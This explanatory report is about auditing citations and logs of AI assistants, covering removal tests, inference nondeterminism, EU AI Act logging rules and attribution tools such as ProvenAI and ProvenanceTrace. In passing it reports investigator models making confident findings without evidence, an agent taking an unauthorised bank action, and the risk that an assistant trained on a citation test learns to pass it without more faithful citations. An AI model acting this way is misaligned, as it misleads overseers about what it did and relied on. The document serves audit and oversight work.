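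If the logs are gone, the text itself may still hold some information. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that slightly alters the token probabilities of each agent in a group, so that an auditor with the right keys can later tell which agent wrote which part. This could identify the agent that wrote "90 days", but not the passage it took the figure from.

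### Replay, changing output and retired models

Some systems replay a run without calling the model. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that stores every response under a hash of the request. During a replay, it supplies the stored response when the same request recurs, and in strict mode it stops at the first event that differs from the log. A replay can show that the surrounding software still behaves as it did. It can't measure a passage's influence, because a removal test sends the model a context without that passage, and the log has no response to that request.

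Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that calling the model again is a new experiment, because providers change their models and the systems around them. The output can vary even at temperature zero with no visible change. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a common reason is that servers process several users' requests together. The size of the batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, and rounding then produces slightly different totals. When two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one ranks first.

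Another reason is that servers save computation by reusing results from earlier requests that began with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on 80 tasks in which a model used tools over several turns, with requests sent one at a time, a fixed seed and a temperature of zero. Repeated runs matched in every token and probability without reuse, but with it Qwen2.5-7B produced different output in 37.4% of tasks at its normal precision and in 82.5% after compression to four bits per weight. Each task involved about ten requests, and one changed token could alter everything after it, so the rates for single answers were probably much lower. Reuse caused no detectable net change in accuracy on a separate set of mathematics questions.

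Operators can make a model's output repeatable, but doing so reduces throughput. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, obtained identical output in 1,000 runs by rewriting the calculations that depend on batch size. This reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and another team later cut the loss to about 34%. In tests described in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output slowed every other request in its batch, reducing throughput by 56%. An operator could avoid slowing other requests by running audits on a separate server.

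This variation affects removal tests less than one might expect, because they score the original claim and don't need the model to write it again. A rounding difference could matter if deleting one passage lowers the claim's log-probability by 0.02, but it hardly matters if deleting both lowers it by 2.20. An auditor who controls the server can turn off reuse and send requests one at a time. Otherwise, the auditor can score the claim several times with the full context and treat any drop smaller than the variation between those scores as undetermined.

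For a closed service, the record should also include fields that show when the system changed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns that identical requests can produce slightly different outputs, and that it provides a seed and a "system_fingerprint" to track changes. An auditor who saw a different fingerprint would know that the November test did not run on the March system.

A replay that compares only final answers can miss important differences in the steps a system took. In Khatchadourian's data, one agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, all three runs quarantined a record with a negative price, but only one also called the tool that alerts a person. The benefits assistant could answer "90 days" every time while retrieving the regulation in one run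 and the leaflet in another.

The record should also state the number of runs, because an operator could make a system look more consistent by running fewer tests. If a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the probability that all runs agree is 73% for three runs but only 43% for eight.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that an operator can trace a result without reproducing the model's output, as long as they keep the inputs, tool interactions, checks and resulting state. This is true when the question is why an organisation accepted an answer. For example, the department can show from stored records that an official approved a letter after seeing the regulation. But someone still has to run the model to find out whether the regulation influenced the assistant's draft.

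Once a provider retires the model, running a removal test on it may be impossible. Testing its successor would only measure how the passages influence the successor. The record can still show what the assistant wrote, which passages it received and whether they support the claim. Operators can prepare by testing a sample of answers before the model is withdrawn, or by saving scores with each answer from a method that takes little compute, such as AT2. With an open model, they can keep a copy of the weights and the software that ran it.

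### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require logs for high-risk AI systems, but its logging rules don't mention a source's influence on an output. Under the main provision, set out on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to monitoring by the provider after the system goes on sale, and to monitoring by the organisations that use it.

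The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention prompts, retrieved passages, model versions or citation bindings. A regulator could argue that an assistant's risks can't be identified without some of these, since the article requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. But an operator could satisfy a narrow reading of the article with a log that is useless for attribution.

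These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. One reason was the delay in technical standards, which may eventually specify what a log should contain. Systems in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

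Providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) must keep the automatic logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*, for providers; European Commission, *Article 26*, for deployers). If the system that gave the March answer kept its logs for only six months, the log could be gone before the dispute began in November. GDS keeps its records for 12 months, which would be long enough.

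Many assistants fall outside these rules. Annex III includes systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits, but an assistant that only explains the deadline to the public probably isn't high-risk. The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office a more flexible power over the systems it supervises directly. The Office can order an operator to provide access to a system and retain any data and documents the Office considers necessary. Such an order could cover passages and prompts, but it can't recover text the operator never stored.

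A fuller record also creates a privacy risk. People who ask about benefits may mention an illness or a debt, and data protection law may limit how long an operator can keep their messages. Public regulations raise no such problem, so an operator could keep the passages and bindings for years and delete the conversations sooner. Once the conversations were deleted, an auditor could no longer rule out that the user had supplied the figure.

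### Why a correct guess is not a finding

A citation such as "[1]" is a label that can refer to something different in each answer. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tested what happens when an investigator has the label but no record of what it refers to. The study used 64 stored cases in which an agent had worked in a simulated bank. Before calling a tool, each agent had to list the inputs on which it based the action.

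In one case, the agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number printed on it. It gave its basis as "in-3". The researchers asked two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to act as investigators and answer three questions:

1. Did the account number appear in the user's own request?
2. Which earlier records contained it?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite?

The log showed that the bill contained the account number, which answered the second question. To answer the third, the investigator also needed a table row identifying "in-3" as the bill. The researchers included that table in one version of the evidence and left it out of another. In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could answer the third question without the table, so the correct response was that the evidence was insufficient.

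| Result in the 28 cases | Sonnet, no table | Sonnet, with table | Luna, no table | Luna, with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct finding that the evidence supports | 0 | 24 | 0 | 21 |
| Correctly declined to decide | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Unsupported finding | 26 | 4 | 21 | 5 |
| Unsupported finding that was nevertheless correct | 22 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet named a cited record in 26 of the 28 cases, and 22 of those answers matched the full record. A test that scored only correctness would have given it 79%, even though it had no evidence for any of the 22. It gave the same answer about the bill with and without the table, but had evidence for that answer only with the table.

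An auditor can't tell the 22 correct guesses from the four wrong ones, because all 26 name a specific record and without the table there is nothing to check them against. Guesses may also fail in the cases where an audit needs them most. An investigator who assumes that agents cite the obvious document will usually be right, but will miss the agent that had the regulation in its context and cited the leaflet. A finding has to rest on evidence that another person could use to confirm or refute it.

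Asking a second model does not solve this. In 11 cases without the table, both models gave the same unsupported answer, which happened to be correct. They may have agreed because they shared an assumption about what agents normally cite.

The table helped a great deal, but the models still misread it, and each answered the third question wrongly in 15 of the 64 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up the labels made no mistakes with or without the table, because it gave no answer when the table was necessary but missing. An auditor has no reason to use a language model for a question that a lookup can settle.

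Yun and colleagues themselves removed the bindings, so the study doesn't show how often real logs lack them. All the cases come from one simulated bank. The study also covers only what the agent cited. A binding can prove that "[1]" referred to the regulation even if the regulation had no influence on the claim.

### ProvenAI's four verdicts

Faizan and Alharthi's system, ProvenAI, combines the citations with the results of its removal test to give each retrieved document one of four verdicts.

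| | Removing it changes the output a lot | Removing it changes the output little |
|---|---|---|
| The answer cites it | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| The answer does not cite it | Uncited influential | Low influence |

This is a sensible way to organise a record because it highlights the two cells where citation and influence disagree. If the benefits assistant cites the regulation but its answer changes only when the leaflet is removed, the regulation counts as a "hallucinated citation" and the leaflet as "uncited influential".

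The name "hallucinated citation" is misleading, because the document exists, the model received it, and it may fully support the claim. If the regulation and the leaflet contain the same figure, removing either one may change very little, so a good citation to the regulation could be labelled hallucinated. The verdicts don't depend on whether the document supports the claim, so an auditor needs a separate column for that.

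There is also little evidence that the gap between citation and influence is widespread. The reported gap rests on the worked example about the two filmmakers' nationality. The main evaluation covered 7,405 questions, but the researchers turned off the influence test because it would have needed about 11 model runs per question. The results list average influence as 0.0000 only because it wasn't measured.

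In the large evaluation, 53.5% of the answers were correct, while the citations scored 71.6% on average against the documents the benchmark lists as evidence. Faizan and Alharthi interpret the 18-point difference as a sign of the same gap. But neither figure measures whether the documents influenced the answers, and a model that cited the right documents but misread them would produce the same difference.

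The threshold is also a problem because it is normally the median score for that answer, and at least half of the documents always score at or above the median. The system retrieves ten documents and allows at most two citations, so when the median sets the threshold, at least five documents count as influential and at least three of them are uncited. The system would then report uncited influence even if the model had relied only on the documents it cited.

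In the worked example, eight of the ten documents counted as influential, which is possible only if at least four had exactly the median score.

The auditor could set a better threshold with a control, by adding an irrelevant passage to the context and recording how much the answer changes when it is removed. Repeating this with many irrelevant passages would show how high a passage can score without any real influence. Only a document that scored clearly above that range would count as influential, and some answers would have no influential documents.

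### ProvenanceTrace: connecting claims to a workflow

An answer may be the last step in a long process, and a record of its retrieved passages won't show which agent supplied a figure. Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *ProvenanceTrace*, present a system that links separate claims to records of the workflow. It works in three stages:

1. It stores documents, tool results, reasoning steps and decisions from the workflow as separate entries with a common format.
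2. It searches those entries for names and keywords from the question and the answer, and ranks the matches by similarity.
3. It splits the answer into claims and checks each one against the best matches. Claims with numbers get a stricter check of the value, unit and scale.

For example, the system would split "revenue of USD 4.2B and net income of USD 0.8B" into two claims and look for evidence for each. An auditor could then trace a disputed figure to a particular tool result instead of reading the whole log.

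The researchers tested it on a financial workflow in which a coordinator directs eight specialised agents, and on general questions checked against Wikipedia.

| | Financial workflow | Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 840 | 723 |
| Claims | 23,093 | 3,082 |
| Supporting evidence among the top five matches | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Claims judged to have support | 87.4% | 69.6% |
| Average time per run | 85 seconds | 161 seconds |

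Saxena and colleagues call the remaining claims hallucinations, but some may be true claims whose evidence the search missed. They acknowledge that the search often returned only partly relevant text from Wikipedia. They used a language model to judge whether the evidence supported each claim, but they haven't yet compared its judgements with people's or compared the system with simpler alternatives. The results show that the system can process many claims, but not how accurate its labels are.

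The higher score for the financial workflow may also be inflated, because the stored entries include text that the agents generated. If one agent invents a profit figure and another repeats it in the final advice, the search may find the first agent's statement and count it as support. An audit record should therefore mark which entries came from outside the system, and a claim supported only by another agent's words should remain unresolved until someone traces those words to an outside source.

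ProvenanceTrace finds its links by comparing texts after the workflow has finished, so they show that an entry supports a claim but not that it influenced the claim. An operator could test for influence by running removal tests on the entries ProvenanceTrace selects. Testing every claim would take a lot of compute, but testing the doubtful ones would be feasible. In the financial test, about 2,900 claims lacked support, or three to four per run.

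### What a known error rate can and cannot tell an auditor

Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 citations, 100 of which name passages the model did not use. A test catches 80% of these 100 but also wrongly flags 10% of the other 900. The numbers are invented, but errors of this size would not be unusual for the methods described so far.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model did not use the passage | 80 | 20 | 100 |
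| The model used the passage | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the 170 citations the test flags, 80 (47%) are bad, so a flag is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The test catches most of the bad citations and rarely flags a good one, but good citations are nine times as common, so flagging even a small share of them produces many wrong flags.

An auditor who only counted flags would report that 17% of citations are unfaithful, which is too high. But if the auditor knows the test's error rates, they can correct the figure. Let p be the true share of bad citations, s the share of them that the test catches, and f the share of good citations that it wrongly flags. The share of all citations that the test flags is

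q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f) = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10

The corrected estimate is 10%, which equals the true value. A mediocre test can support a good estimate for a whole system because the auditor can subtract the expected number of wrong flags without knowing which flags are wrong.

With 1,000 citations, chance alone makes the estimate of bad citations uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way. Uncertainty about the error rates can matter more. If the auditor measured the 10% rate of wrong flags on only 200 good citations, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 14%. The estimate of bad citations would then be about 15% at the low end of that range and 4% at the high end. Error rates measured on special test cases, such as Abbas and colleagues' edited figures, may also not hold for ordinary statements.

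The test's error rates must also stay the same over time. If the share of flagged citations rises from 17% to 24% and the error rates haven't changed, the share of bad citations has doubled to 20%. But the same rise could occur with no increase in bad citations if the test began to flag 18% of good ones. An update that adds duplicate pages to the index could cause this, because removal tests underrate passages that repeat each other. The auditor would need to remeasure the error rates after any such change.

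None of this establishes whether one particular citation is bad. If the test flags the citation of the regulation, the 47% describes flagged citations in general and doesn't account for what the auditor could find out about this answer. For example, a wrong flag would be much more likely if the context also contained a leaflet with the same figure.

The percentage also depends on how the case reached the auditor. If half of the citations people complain about are bad, about 89% of the same test's flags on them would be right. An auditor with a single complaint seldom knows which group it belongs to, and can't assume that the figure for ordinary answers applies.

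Running the test again may not help, because the errors of attribution methods often have a common cause. Leave-one-out, AttriBoT and ARC-JSD, for example, can all give a low score to a passage because another passage repeats it. If the errors of two tests were independent, a second flag would raise the chance that a citation is bad from 47% to 88%. When the errors share a cause, a second flag can make the auditor more confident in the same mistake. The auditor would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as the effect of deleting both passages together.

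### Four kinds of audit

| Kind of audit | What it has to decide | Errors it can bear |
|---|---|---|
| System-wide monitoring | How common a problem is and whether it is growing | Many, if their rates are known and stable |
| Choosing claims for human review | Which answers people should check first | Many wrong flags, and some missed cases if people also check a random sample |
| Incident investigation | What caused a known failure | False leads, if a further test can rule them out |
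| Individual dispute | What happened in one answer | Very few, because one person bears the result |

Imperfect methods are most useful for system-wide monitoring. An operator could report each month what share of citations name passages the assistant didn't use, for example about 10%, along with the margin of error. The figure becomes less reliable if developers train the assistant on the same test, because the assistant might learn to produce citations that pass it, which would lower the reported rate without necessarily making the citations more faithful. The operator should therefore keep at least one test out of training.

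When people can't check every answer, a test can help them choose which to check even if about half its flags are wrong. In the example, reviewers who check the 170 flagged citations will see 80 of the 100 bad ones, while 170 citations chosen at random would include only about 17. The other 20 bad citations are among the 830 without a flag, so reviewers should also check some of those to estimate how many the test misses.

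Reviewers can judge whether a cited passage supports the claim and whether the document is in force, which is often what matters to the public. They can't tell by reading whether the passage influenced the answer, so checking whether a flag was correct requires further tests on that answer. Reviewers should therefore decide what to check first based on the possible harm as well as the flags. A doubtful citation for a benefits deadline should be checked before one for a building's opening hours.

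In an incident investigation, the investigator knows the failure and is looking for its cause. A ranked list of passages is useful even if most of them did not contribute, because the investigator can remove each one and run the model again. Methods that trace planted text are already accurate enough for this in many of the attacks researchers have tried. A search for sufficient sets might also find a single passage that reproduces the wrong answer by itself, which would be further evidence that the passage caused it.

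An investigation can fail to find the cause if the failure doesn't happen again. Earlier in their work, Yun and colleagues tried a removal test on the one incident that qualified. They ran the agent twice with the suspected text and twice without it, but the unauthorised action never recurred, so they could not tell whether removing the text made any difference. Many more runs might have settled it, but an investigator should be prepared to leave the cause undetermined.

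An individual dispute often doesn't require attribution. Suppose the limit has fallen to 60 days, the assistant told someone they had 90, and the office refused their claim on day 80. A stored copy of the answer and the regulation in force would show that the assistant misinformed them. What the claimant is owed may not depend on whether the assistant took the figure from the leaflet or from its training.

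The source of the figure could matter a great deal if the department and the company that supplied the model disagree about who should pay. The department would be at fault for leaving the leaflet in the index, and the company might be at fault if the model had ignored the passages and answered from memory. If, over many runs, the model gives 60 days without the leaflet and 90 days with it, that is strong evidence that the leaflet supplied the figure. If the model gives 90 days either way, the leaflet may still have supplied the figure in the original answer, and an error rate measured on other answers can't settle whether the figure came from the leaflet or from memory.
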